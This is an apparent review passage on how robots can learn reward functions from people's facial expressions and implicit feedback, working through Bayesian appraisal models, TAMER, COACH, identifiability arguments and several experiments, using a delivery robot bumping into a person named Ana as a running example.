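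Wu and colleagues tested whether participants were reasoning in a roughly Bayesian way. They asked separate groups to estimate each factor in the formula, combined the estimates, and compared the results with the test groups' conclusions. The correlations were about 0.95 or higher in the main experiments, but without the emotional reactions, they fell below 0.15 for the plane-crash scenario. A statistical model that linked features of the event directly to mental states, without modeling cause and effect, reached a median correlation of 0.58 on cases it hadn't seen, compared with 0.96 for the Bayesian model.

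This is strong evidence about how people reason, but weaker evidence that their conclusions are correct. Grace is fictional, and the researchers chose her expressions to fit her supposed desires and beliefs. Participants also had only two desires and two beliefs to choose from, whereas the robot has no such list for Ana.

### Smiles in dilemma games

In games with money at stake, what a player's smile suggests about their goals depends on the outcome it follows. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two players each invest in a green or a blue project. If both choose green, each gets 5 points, and if both choose blue, each gets 3. If they choose differently, the one who chose blue gets 7 and the other gets 2. A partner who smiles after both players choose green seems to want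 to cooperate. A partner who smiles the same way after taking the 7 seems to want to exploit the other player.

De Melo, Carnevale, Read and Gratch tested this account in 2014. Ong and colleagues report that participants inferred cooperative or competitive intentions from their partner's expressions, and that these inferences helped explain how the participants then played. Research on negotiation also supports the account. The review *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* describes evidence that an opponent's happy or angry face affects the concessions people make, and argues that the effect varies because people use the face to infer what the opponent is thinking.

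But a partner's behaviour can matter more than their face. In *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (de Melo and Terada, 2020), participants played a 20-round version of the game with computer characters they believed were people. The characters' expressions raised or lowered cooperation when the characters played generously, but had no effect when they played an extortionate strategy, perhaps because participants had already learned from that strategy what their partner wanted. Similarly, if Ana has taken the stairs every day since the bump, the robot should probably give that more weight than her expression when they next meet.

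### Wants that a designer might not list

Any reverse appraisal starts from a forward model, which predicts emotions from what a person wants. Houlihan and colleagues built one using *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The researchers' program infers a player's beliefs and preferences from the choice, works out how the player would appraise the result, and converts the appraisals into predictions of 20 emotions, including guilt and envy.

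The program could match human observers' predictions only if it assumed that players cared about fairness and a good reputation as well as money. These social preferences contributed to the predictions for nearly every emotion. The researchers were modelling observers' intuitions and did not check what the players felt. A list of Ana's concerns that includes only contact and delay leaves out social preferences like these. She may have minded that the robot treated her like a piece of furniture, or that Ben saw it happen.

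Large language models could help by suggesting possibilities that designers forget, and researchers have begun to test them on this kind of reasoning. *CogToM* (2026) is a benchmark of 46 tasks. One of them, which cites Repacholi and Gopnik, tests whether a model understands that people can have different desires. Others cover emotions that depend on someone's beliefs, or require the model to identify which event probably came before a reaction. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) uses hand-made test cases based on appraisal theory. A high score on such tests would be encouraging, but famous experiments are likely to appear in a model's training text. Before it could describe an event to a model, the robot would also have to work out from its sensors what had happened.

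### When Ana has misunderstood

A person reacts to an event as she understands it, and Ana may be wrong about what happened. She may think the robot hit her on purpose, or that someone was steering it as a joke. Her appraisal would then include blame, and she might be angry about a knock she would have forgiven as an accident. If the robot assumes she knows it was an accident, it can explain her anger only by concluding that she strongly dislikes contact.

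More invented numbers show the size of the error. Before the bump, the robot gives equal odds to Ana minding accidental contact a lot or a little. If she believes the bump was an accident, the chance that she reacts angrily is 60% if she minds a lot and 10% if she minds a little. If she believes it was deliberate, the chances are 90% and 70%. When she reacts angrily, a robot that assumes she believed it was an accident becomes 86% confident that she minds a lot. A robot that allows a 30% chance that she believed it was deliberate becomes only 71% confident. If it knew that she believed it was deliberate, it would be 56% confident, barely above the initial 50%.

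For this reason, the robot would use the formula to infer desires and beliefs together, but the experiments with Grace suggest that a single facial expression often won't be enough to identify the belief. The robot may need to hear Ana ask, "Did you do that on purpose?" An explanation may then help more than keeping farther away from her.

The robot's own manner could also make a person's expressions harder to interpret. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues found that people enjoyed cooperating more when their partner displayed cooperative expressions, even if the partner played selfishly. If this carries over to robots, an apologetic chirp might soften Ana's frown without changing how much she minds being hit.

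### Causes the robot cannot see

Ana may also be frowning about something the robot never observed, such as a phone call. Ong and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to unseen causes too. A cause is a good candidate if it was likely to happen and likely to produce the emotion. For example, failing an exam is a better explanation for a friend's sadness if the friend is a student, and a worse one if the friend is crying hysterically. In their experiments with gambles, this calculation accurately predicted people's guesses about results they hadn't seen. But those participants knew all the possible results, whereas the robot doesn't know everything that might have happened to Ana that morning.

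The "something else" row in the corridor table is a partial safeguard, since it lets the robot attribute a frown to causes it can't name. It works for causes unrelated to the robot, such as a phone call, but badly for one that is present wherever the robot goes. If Ana can't stand the whine of the robot's motor, which isn't listed in the table, she frowns at the bump and again when the robot blocks her way, because the motor is running both times. With the chances from the table, the robot then mistakenly gives delay a probability of 0.71, making it as confident as it was earlier about contact.

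*Deriving meaning from others' emotions* points out that most studies of what people infer from emotions make the cause clear, for example by showing a reaction to someone's test result, so they offer little guidance on situations where it isn't. Ana's gaze would help the robot find the cause, and so would her face before the bump, since a frown that was already there can't be a reaction to the collision. The robot also needs a way to record what an emotion is directed at. Ong, Soh and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing*, observe that models often store an emotion as a number or a set of numbers, such as anger at 6 out of 7, which leaves out whom or what the person is angry at.

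Recent work uses AI models to supply this missing link, but not always in a way that would suit a robot in a corridor. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026) sets out steps for reasoning about emotion in recorded conversations. A model uses the speaker's words, voice and face to infer an appraisal, such as blame or a blocked goal. It then looks for the earlier remark that best explains the appraisal, preferring the most recent if several fit. It must not use outside facts, and it must name a cause even when the evidence is weak. This may be reasonable when the task is to find a cause within the recording, but a delivery robot that followed the same instructions would attribute Ana's frown to the bump when the phone call had caused it.

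## Turning reactions into a reward function

After seeing Ana frown and later look calm, the robot estimates a 0.71 probability that she minds contact. To choose a route, it also needs an estimate of how bad a bump is compared with a slower delivery, and a rule for changing its behaviour as it sees more reactions.

### The formal problem

Cui and colleagues define the problem of learning from implicit human feedback with eight components:

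$$\langle S, A, T, R^{\mathcal{H}}, X^{\mathcal{H}}, \Xi, d_0, \gamma \rangle$$

The states $S$, actions $A$, transition function $T$ and discount factor $\gamma$ are those of an ordinary Markov decision process, and $d_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state. $R^{\mathcal{H}}$ is the hidden reward. $X^{\mathcal{H}}$ is the set of reactions the robot might observe, such as a frown or a step back. The function $\Xi$ gives the probability of each reaction, given the hidden reward and the states and actions so far.

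Ana's face can change at any moment, so her reactions aren't synchronized with the robot's actions. The states also have to include anything about her that affects her reactions, such as a bad night's sleep, even if it doesn't affect the delivery. The problem resembles a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which the agent can't see the whole state, but here the agent can't see the reward.

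The robot doesn't know $\Xi$ either. That function has to account for how often annoyed people scowl and what else might have upset Ana, so designers have to make assumptions about it. They have treated a reaction as the reward itself, as a judgement of what the agent just did, or as evidence about a hidden reward. Depending on the designers' choice, a robot can learn quite different things from the same frown.

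### The frown as the reward

The simplest approach is to put a number on the frown and use it as $r$ in the Q-learning rule. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting and no reward for the delivery itself. The short route takes 10 steps and includes one bump, and the detour takes 14 steps with no bump. If a frown counts as −1, the short route scores −11 and the detour −14, so the robot keeps bumping into Ana. If the designer counts a frown as −5 instead, the short route scores −15 and the robot goes round her. But the designer would then be guessing how much she minds, which is what the robot was supposed to learn from her. The robot would also get no penalty for bumping into people who have their backs to it, because it couldn't see them frown.

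Praise causes a different problem in tasks that end. In his O'Reilly interview, Brad Knox describes experiments in which people trained an agent to get out of a maze. Many of them gave more rewards than punishments, and they rewarded the agent for getting closer to the exit. Reaching the exit ended the task and the rewards, so the agent learned never to leave, which was the right policy for maximising reward.

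A small example shows why. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for each step towards the exit and −0.5 for each step away. When the agent is one step from the exit, it can leave and collect a final 1. It can also step back and forward for ever, with a return of

$$-0.5 + \gamma - 0.5\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 - \dots = \frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.9, pacing returns about 2.1, so the agent stays in the maze. Pacing beats leaving whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.82.

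Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and trace it to people's bias towards positive reward. Their *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* reports six experiments on related questions, including how far ahead the agent should look and whether the task has an end. An agent that maximizes only its next reward would leave the maze, because the last step earns 1 and stepping back earns −0.5. But it can't plan, so it depends on the trainer to judge each step with the whole task in mind.

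The delivery robot could have the same problem. People may smile when they see it coming with a parcel. If smiles are the reward and handing over the parcel ends the trip, the robot gets the most reward by lingering outside the door. But people rarely smile at a robot for not bumping into them, so most of its feedback could instead be frowns. If frowns count as negative reward, the robot would then do best by staying on its charger.

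### The frown as a judgement of an action

TAMER, the button-trained system from 2009, treats each press as a complete judgement of a recent action. It learns a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts how the trainer would rate action $a$ in state $s$, then picks the action with the highest predicted rating:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{H}(s,a)$$

It does not add up future ratings, so it has no reason to pace back and forth in a maze to collect them. In the corridor, Ana's frown would lower the predicted rating for driving on when someone is in the way, so the robot would turn aside. The robot doesn't consider the length of the detour, so it would go around Ana even if that took an hour, unless someone also frowned at it for being late.

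TAMER assumes that people's ratings of an action don't depend on how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked online participants to train it to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. In the first two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw an "alright" dog that avoided them by a longer route, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route.

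Everyone saw the same first step in that round, but participants who had seen the bad dog rated that step 9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 after the "alright" dog and −10.8 after the good one. People were apparently rating whether the dog had improved. The ratings varied widely within each group. The participants were also teaching on purpose, so involuntary frowns might not follow the same pattern, but it would make sense if they did, because appraisals also depend on expectations.

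MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback is close to what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return the agent expects if it keeps following its current policy $\pi$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return it expects if it takes action $a$ first. Suppose Ana values being rammed at −10, being brushed past at −4 and being avoided at 0. If the robot nearly always rams people, brushing past her has an advantage of about 6, and she may look relieved. If it nearly always goes round people, brushing past her has an advantage of about −4, and she frowns. If the robot recorded her relief as a reward, it would wrongly conclude that people like being brushed against.

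Their algorithm, COACH, uses each piece of feedback $f$ as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Positive feedback makes the action more likely in that state, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence leaves its likelihood unchanged. This suits how people teach, because they tend to praise an agent less as it improves, and the advantage of an action also shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it.

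The difference showed up when one of the researchers trained a small wheeled robot with both systems. COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer rewarded TAMER many times for staying still in front of a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it one small reward, and it drove forward. Because this reward was smaller than the earlier ones, it lowered TAMER's estimate for staying still below its estimate for driving forward. Under COACH, any positive feedback for staying still would have made staying still more likely. But this was a demonstration with a single trainer, an expert who knew how the algorithms worked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human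 Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to agents that learn from raw images in the game *Minecraft*.

### Reactions that come late or early

By the time Ana frowns, the robot is already doing something else. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay for deliberate feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and their robot chose a new action every 33 milliseconds. The robot could therefore take about 24 actions between the one the trainer meant to judge and the button press.

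In their tests, TAMER spread each press evenly over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. COACH skipped back six actions, or about 0.2 seconds, and then used an eligibility trace, a running record of past actions in which older ones count for less. For ordinary feedback, the weight fell by 5% per action, so it halved in just under half a second. For the largest reward, the weight took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a whole manoeuvre at once.

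Suppose the delivery robot acts every 0.2 seconds and Ana frowns 0.6 seconds after the bump. TAMER's window then covers four actions: the last moment of the approach, the bump, stopping and backing away. Each gets a quarter of the blame, even though stopping and backing away were sensible. The robot can correct this over time, because it will also stop and back away at times when nobody frowns.

Reactions can also come before the event, as Cui and colleagues point out. If Ana sees the robot coming and frowns half a second before it bumps into her, a window that covers only the time before the frown will attribute it to the robot driving along the corridor and miss the bump. Extending the window past the frown would include the bump, but would spread the blame over more actions. Some expressions are also small muscle movements that last less than half a second, so the camera may miss them.

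### The frown as evidence

The robot can instead keep a separate estimate of the hidden reward and use each reaction to update it. It then plans with that estimate, weighing Ana's wishes against the length of the trip. This is how the earlier corridor table treated her frown. Suppose a bump costs 10 if Ana minds contact and nothing if she doesn't. The robot multiplies 10 by the probability that she minds, then adds the cost of the steps:

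| What the robot has seen | Probability that Ana minds contact | Expected cost of the bump | Total for the short route | Total for the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.40 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 14 |
| A frown after the bump | 0.57 | 5.7 | 15.7 | 14 |
| A calm face when blocked | 0.71 | 7.1 | 17.1 | 14 |

Before the bump, the two routes are equally good. One frown is enough to make the detour better, even though the robot still gives a 43% chance to other explanations. It doesn't need to be sure that Ana minds, because the detour adds only four steps.

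The result depends heavily on the penalty of 10. If bumping into someone who minds has a penalty of 5, the expected penalty after both observations is only about 3.6, and the robot should still drive through Ana. It should go round her only if the probability that she minds is above 0.8. Taking the detour also stops the robot from getting more evidence about whether Ana minds, because it no longer bumps into her. If it was wrong about her, it may go on making slow deliveries indefinitely.

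### Whether a frown is a choice

To update its estimate, the robot needs to know how likely a frown is under each possible reward. The earlier table used invented chances. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, offers a general way to calculate them by treating whatever a person does as a choice among options. The designer specifies a set of options $C$ and a grounding function $\psi$, which matches each option to something the robot could do. The probability that the person picks option $c^*$, given a reward function $r$, is then

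$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*)))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}$$

People are more likely to choose options with higher rewards, and $\beta$ sets how strongly reward affects their choices. When $\beta$ is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they almost always choose the option with the highest reward.

Jeon and colleagues suggest that a reward corresponds to what the robot did, and a punishment to what the person had expected it to do. Suppose Ana can frown or stay calm. Staying calm then corresponds to the short route the robot took, and frowning to the detour she expected. The detour is worth −14 whether or not she minds contact, while the short route is worth −20 if she minds and −10 if she doesn't. With $\beta$ at 0.2, she would frown 77% of the time if she minds and 31% of the time if she doesn't, so one frown raises the robot's probability that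 she minds from 0.40 to 0.62. With $\beta$ at 1, the same frown raises it to 0.97.

Overestimating $\beta$ therefore makes the robot far too confident. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that, in simulations with simple navigation tasks, setting $\beta$ too high did much more harm than setting it too low. The paper recommends erring on the low side, which seems even more advisable when the robot learns from faces.

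But Ana may not have chosen to frown. Jeon and colleagues include information that people "leak" without meaning to communicate, such as the state of a room. Still, Alice chose to walk round her vase because she wanted to keep it, so it's reasonable to assume her behaviour roughly served her reward. A startled frown may serve no purpose, and Ana didn't compare it with other faces she could have made.

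If Crivelli and Fridlund are right that a scowl is a way to make someone back off, it fits the formula quite well, though the options would have to reflect who is watching. If a scowl is more like a symptom of annoyance, it can still be evidence even though the person didn't choose it, just as a fever is evidence of an infection. Cui and colleagues' function $\Xi$ requires only that different rewards make different reactions likely. The probabilities of those reactions would then have to come from data on how people react, because there would be no reason to expect an assumption of rough rationality to predict them. Jeon and colleagues accept that their framework won't fit every kind of feedback.

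A related idea of theirs works even if the frown was involuntary. When people can respond in several ways, the one they use is also informative. If the robot has a red stop button and Ana frowns without pressing it, the bump probably wasn't a disaster. Not pressing the button was a choice if she knew about it and had time to reach it.

Deliberate behaviour can also be misleading. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, studies people who give in to temptation and act against what they would want on reflection. She shows that a system that treats them as rational cannot recover what they would want on reflection from their choices in the moment. Her solution is to ask which set of options they would rather face later, since people who expect to be tempted may prefer a smaller set. Frowns can probably mislead in the same way. For example, Ana may scowl at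 a robot that interrupts her with a reminder she asked for that morning.

### Rewards that fit the same reactions

Even if the robot could watch Ana for years, it might be unable to settle on one reward function. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call a model of human preferences identifiable if unlimited data from it would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one.

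Some differences between reward functions don't matter. If the robot doubles every penalty in the corridor, the best route stays the same. But adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best route when routes have different lengths. If the robot adds 2, each step gives a reward of 1 instead of a penalty of 1. The detour is then worth 14 and the short route at most 10, so the robot takes the detour even if Ana doesn't mind contact, and an even longer detour would score higher. The agent in the maze had much the same incentive.

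When a robot learns by asking people to compare two short clips of behaviour, its designers usually assume that people compare the total reward in each. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every step raises both totals by the same amount, so the robot can't detect the constant from the answers. Knox and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the comparisons aren't guaranteed to identify the reward function when routes can differ in length.

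Knox and colleagues suggest that people instead judge clips by regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. In one of their examples, one car is speeding towards a wall when the clip ends, and another escapes a similar crash with a scrape. Adding up rewards favours the first car because it hasn't touched anything yet, while regret favours the second. They prove that preferences based on regret are identifiable, and the regret model also predicted people's real preferences better in a grid-world task. But the model compares behaviour with the best possible, whereas participants in the dog experiment seemed to compare the dog with its own past. People may do both, depending on whether they are comparing two clips or reacting to an agent they know.

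A deeper problem is that people aren't fully rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy $\pi$ and has to find a pair for which

$$p(R) = \pi$$

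For any reward function, some planner would produce the behaviour the observer has seen. Ana might dislike bumps and frown at things she dislikes, enjoy bumps and frown at things she enjoys, or want nothing and simply frown after bumps. All three explanations predict the same frowns. More observation doesn't help, because the problem remains even if the observer knows what Ana would do in every situation.

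Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward, turn the sensible explanation into its opposite, so the two programs are about equally long. The explanation in which Ana wants nothing is probably shorter than the sensible one, which has to describe human biases in detail. For instance, it would have to include that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers can change what they will pay for goods, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

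Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and conclude that they can't come from observation alone. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some of these assumptions. For the delivery robot, the assumption that people tend to frown at things they dislike might be enough to rule out the possibility that Ana enjoys being hit. Designers could reasonably build that in, but it wouldn't be enough to determine how much she minds.

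Ghosal and colleagues' experiments suggest a way to put numbers on such assumptions. They gave people a known reward to pursue, asked for feedback on it, and chose the value of $\beta$ that best explained the answers. This improved later estimates of unknown rewards, even when the feedback was systematically biased. The result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the researchers already knew the reward during calibration. The extra information can be modest, since the simulations used four known rewards with five answers for each. Cui and colleagues similarly gave participants a known interest in the outcome by paying them according to the agent's success.

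Milli proposes starting from one signal whose meaning is fairly clear. In a system she tested on Twitter with millions of users, choosing "don't show me this" counted as strong evidence that someone didn't value a post. The system used that signal to work out what likes, clicks and replies indicated. Similarly, if Ana sometimes told the delivery robot to keep away, it could learn which of her expressions usually went with those requests, though it would still be assuming that she meant them.

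## Experiments in which watchers' reactions taught a machine

A machine that learns a reward from people's faces may learn the wrong one. To check, researchers need another way to find out what those people wanted. Mostly, they have either paid people to want a particular outcome or asked them what they thought, and this choice affects how far each result applies to Ana.

### Watching a taxi earn money

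Cui and colleagues had seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watch a simulated taxi drive around an eight-by-eight grid, without asking them to teach the taxi or to be expressive. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. Each participant started with $12 in poker chips, spent $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions, and gained or lost chips according to how the taxi did. At the end, they exchanged their remaining chips for a gift card.

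The taxi was designed to drive badly. After each pickup or collision, it picked a target at random from the three kinds of object, and it sometimes switched targets on the way, because the researchers thought broken expectations would produce more reactions. The poker chips and a choice of vehicle before each session were also meant to make people care, though the choice changed only the taxi's appearance.

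The researchers then trained a reaction mapping, a model that estimates from recorded reactions how good an event was for the person. Software measured the watcher's facial action units and head position 30 times a second, then extracted the rhythm of nods and head shakes. A small neural network used the measurements from a short period after each event to assign a probability to each of the three rewards. The version that did best in testing used only reactions after the event, although people can also react before it.

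The network received no information about the grid or the taxi's moves, so in principle it could work on a different task. It learned only from moments when the taxi had hit or picked up something, which made its job easier because it didn't have to detect whether a face was reacting to anything.

To get from faces to a reward function, the program considered the six ways of assigning the three rewards to the three kinds of object. It updated its belief in each with

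$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(q \mid x, m)\,P(m)$$

where $m$ is one of the six assignments, $x$ is the reaction and $q$ is the event. Suppose the taxi hits a red object, and the network gives a 60% chance that the watcher's face is a response to losing $5, 30% to losing $1 and 10% to gaining $6. Two of the six assignments make red the $5 loss, and each of them goes from 17% to 30%. If the taxi hits red again and the network gives the same reading, each goes up to 39%. One face doesn't settle much, but a session contains many events.

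### Six researchers try the same job

Before training the network, all six researchers tried its task themselves. Each watched a shortened session from every participant, with plain colours hiding what the objects were, and ranked the three colours by reward. They scored the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing.

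Their mean score was 0.209, which means they ordered about 60% of the three possible pairs of objects correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the six scored 0.569, or about 78% of pairs, and was the only one to score significantly better than chance after a correction for the number of people tested. One scored −0.176, worse than the average for guessing. The best score suggests that the faces contained enough information to rank the rewards, but most of the people who had designed the experiment couldn't reliably extract it.

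Two of the researchers also labelled the gestures in the recordings without seeing what the taxi was doing. Frowns tended to go with bad events and nods with good ones, and the gesture usually began about a second and a half after the event. Smiles were common but weren't associated with either kind of event, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as praise.

It was also hard to tell from a single gesture whether someone was reacting to losing $1 or losing $5. These faces were a better guide to whether people minded than to how much, which is a problem for the delivery robot because it needs to know how much Ana minds a bump.

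### From recordings to a live taxi

The trained mapping did better than guessing on sessions that the researchers had held back. If it had only been guessing, the chance of a result at least this good would have been 0.0024 (the p-value). Those sessions came from the same 17 people, so the network had already trained on examples of how each of them reacted.

The live test used ten new people, each for one session. As the taxi drove, it used the watcher's face to update the probability of each reward assignment, and it followed a policy that suited the most probable one. In nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a random policy would. In seven, the assignment that was most probable at the end led to optimal behaviour. Two of the six assignments ranked the passenger first, so a random guess would probably have led to optimal behaviour about a third of the time.

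Beating a random policy is an easy test, and Cui and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary. It is still the part of the study closest to the corridor example, because the taxi improved while it was running by learning from the facial expressions of strangers who had not been asked to teach it.

Fourteen of the original participants also watched a real robot arm sort rubbish. They earned $2 when it put a can in the recycling bin and lost $1 when it put in anything else. The researchers adapted the mapping to classify reactions only as positive or negative, without training it on any reactions to the arm. They averaged its outputs over each sequence of movements and over all the watchers. The resulting ranking of eight sequences correlated with the true ranking at 0.70 (p = 0.034).

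That is a good result for a network trained on reactions to a cartoon taxi. It shows transfer to a new task but not to new people, because the training data included these watchers' taxi sessions. The ranking also pooled many people's faces for each sequence, while the delivery robot will usually have only Ana's.

### What the payment settles and what it hides

Because the watchers' pay depends on what the taxi does, the researchers know the reward function. If the taxi hits a parked car, the watcher loses $5, and the researchers can label the watcher's facial expression with that loss. Without such labels, it would be difficult to train a mapping from reactions to rewards.

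But the payment also removes most of the problem the robot has with Ana. Everyone in the experiment wanted the same things in the same proportions, so the network didn't have to account for some people hating roadblocks and others not caring. It also didn't have to infer which aspect of an event someone minded, because the taxi couldn't frighten anyone or spill their coffee.

The labels also rest on the assumption that people cared only about the money. A student who found the crashes funny might have smiled at losing $5. The training data would have recorded that smile as a reaction to a bad event, even if it accurately reflected the student's enjoyment. Such mislabeling could be part of the reason smiles were uninformative.

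The money gave people a reason to keep watching, and they sat in an isolated room with little else to look at. Cui and colleagues point out that people in ordinary settings are often busy with their own tasks, so a system would first have to infer whether a person was reacting to it. The mapping also doesn't account for changes in what people expect of an agent.

### Sketches and jokes

Jaques and colleagues didn't need to pay anyone, because their drawing program only had to please its viewers. To learn which expressions meant that someone was pleased, they ran a pilot in which seven people rated 30 sketches while a webcam recorded their faces. Ratings correlated positively with contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41). The program learned from implicit feedback, but the researchers first used explicit ratings to work out how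 to interpret it.

In the main experiment, the researchers measured each of the 28 viewers' expressions relative to that viewer's average. The drawing program represents every sketch as a list of 128 numbers. One network learned to predict viewers' expressions from those numbers, and a second learned to change the numbers so that the predicted expressions improved. The second network apparently learned that people smile more at cats with large, smiling faces and whiskers.

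In the blind comparison, people chose the adjusted program's sketch over the original program's about 62% of the time. In a separate test with 76 people, the adjusted program's sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness on viewers' faces. Contentment and concentration also moved in the intended direction, but those changes could have been due to chance.

These gains came from very noisy data. One user smiled broadly at a drawing no better than a scribble. Some people smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings, or at their own face on the screen. Viewers also tended to look sadder as they saw more sketches. The method could probably cope because the program subtracted each person's average reaction, which corrected for people who smile at everything, and because it learned from hundreds of reactions together, so one misplaced smile had little influence.

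*How to Shape the Humor of a Robot* (Weber, Ritschel and colleagues, 2018) describes a joke-telling robot that used the listener's smiles and laughs directly as its reward. The robot could choose among types of joke, grimaces, sounds and combinations of these. Its reward was the average of the probabilities of a smile and a laugh, measured from the punchline to the end of the performance. In a study with 24 participants, the learning robot told jokes significantly better than a version that didn't learn. Listeners who formed a poor opinion of the robot early on seemed slow to change it.

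The researchers had marked the punchline of every joke in advance, so the robot could check for a reaction at the right moment. A contact sensor could provide the same timing for a delivery robot, at least for bumps. But a smile in the corridor may not mean that the delivery went well, whereas a laugh is more or less what counts as success for a robot comedian.

### People with something else to do

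Candon's study came closer to office conditions by giving people a task of their own. Participants played two online games of *Space Invaders* with a computer-controlled partner while their webcams recorded them. In one game the partner crossed to their side to help while it still had enemies on its own side, and in the other it finished its own side first. Of the 194 people in the final data, 116 preferred the partner that finished its own side first, 50 preferred the one that helped earlier and 28 had no preference. The final data left out another 166 participants for reasons that included poor internet connections and too little webcam footage, and a robot in a corridor would also fail to capture many faces.

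Candon then trained models to predict each person's preference and scored them with F1, which combines the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, averaged over the three possible answers. A perfect model scores 1. Always predicting the late helper scores 0.25, and guessing answers in proportion to how often people gave each one scores 0.33.

Models that used only the questionnaires people filled in after each game scored between 0.50 and 0.52. Adding measurements of the face, gaze and head raised the best score to 0.56, and adding information about what happened in the game raised it to 0.60. Adding the reactions improved three of the four types of model but lowered the fourth's score from 0.50 to 0.47.

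The test was demanding in one respect, because the questionnaires already asked whether people liked the partner's behaviour and found it annoying, so the faces had to add something to those direct answers. But Candon tried many ways of supplying the reactions and reported the best scores, which tends to make a small gain look somewhat larger than it is. The models also never had to work from faces alone, as the delivery robot might. The partner didn't learn during the games, so the experiment tested prediction and not whether reactions could change the partner's behaviour.

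The gain from game information fits the earlier argument that a face is hard to interpret without knowing the situation. A robot that recorded Ana's expression but not its own speed and distance from her at the time would lose useful evidence.

### Reactions that fade

Candon and colleagues have since released REACT, two sets of recordings that pair people's reactions to a robot with their explicit ratings of it. In the first, 72 people played six games of *Space Invaders* with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and pressed keys to tell it how it was doing. In the second, 40 people sat for a robot photographer that told jokes and changed its pose between shots. Together, the sets contain more than 1,000 minutes of interaction.

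In both experiments, people's faces became less active over time. The players reacted more when the robot came over to their side in the third and fourth games than in the fifth and sixth. Time may not be the only cause, because in the later games the robot came over just once, after finishing its own side, which may have been less surprising. In the photographer experiment, the decline was slight, and people became more expressive within each short series of actions before a photograph.

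A fainter frown at the tenth bump may therefore not mean that Ana minds it less, as with the office staff who had come to expect bumps. Candon suggests that models should account for the history of an interaction, though this would require a way to tell tolerance from fatigue.

### Learning from what people do with a pizza

Candon's method for the pizza-making task, called PIE, uses a person's physical actions, not facial expressions, as implicit feedback. The robot passes ingredients to the person, who assembles the pizza. The person may want the cheese on before the sauce, for example, or no more than two ingredients on the table at once. The person can press one of two buttons to approve or disapprove of what the robot does.

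PIE assumes that the person tends to choose actions with a high value of

$$R_H(s,a) = R_{\text{goal}}(s,a) + \lambda\, w \cdot \phi_H(s,a)$$

Here $R_{\text{goal}}$ rewards progress with the pizza, $\phi_H$ describes how an action relates to the possible preferences, $w$ gives the weight of each preference, and $\lambda$ sets how much preferences count compared with progress. The robot's own reward uses the same weights $w$. If someone puts the cheese on first when the sauce was also within reach, the robot raises its estimate of how much that order matters, and can pass the cheese first next time. A button press changes the same weights, but the robot treats it as a judgement of its own action instead of the person's.

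| Feedback used | Error in weights, simulated people, ten pizzas | Error in weights, 21 real people, three pizzas | Robot actions that went against the preference, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.005 | 47% |
| Actions only | 0.24 | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.849 | 36% |

In simulation, combining the two sources was clearly better. With real people, the differences in the weights could have been chance (p = 0.07), and using actions alone led to slightly fewer wrong moves than using both. Each participant had picked a preference from a set list, so Candon knew the right answer. The robot didn't adapt during the session, because the learning was done afterwards on the recorded data.

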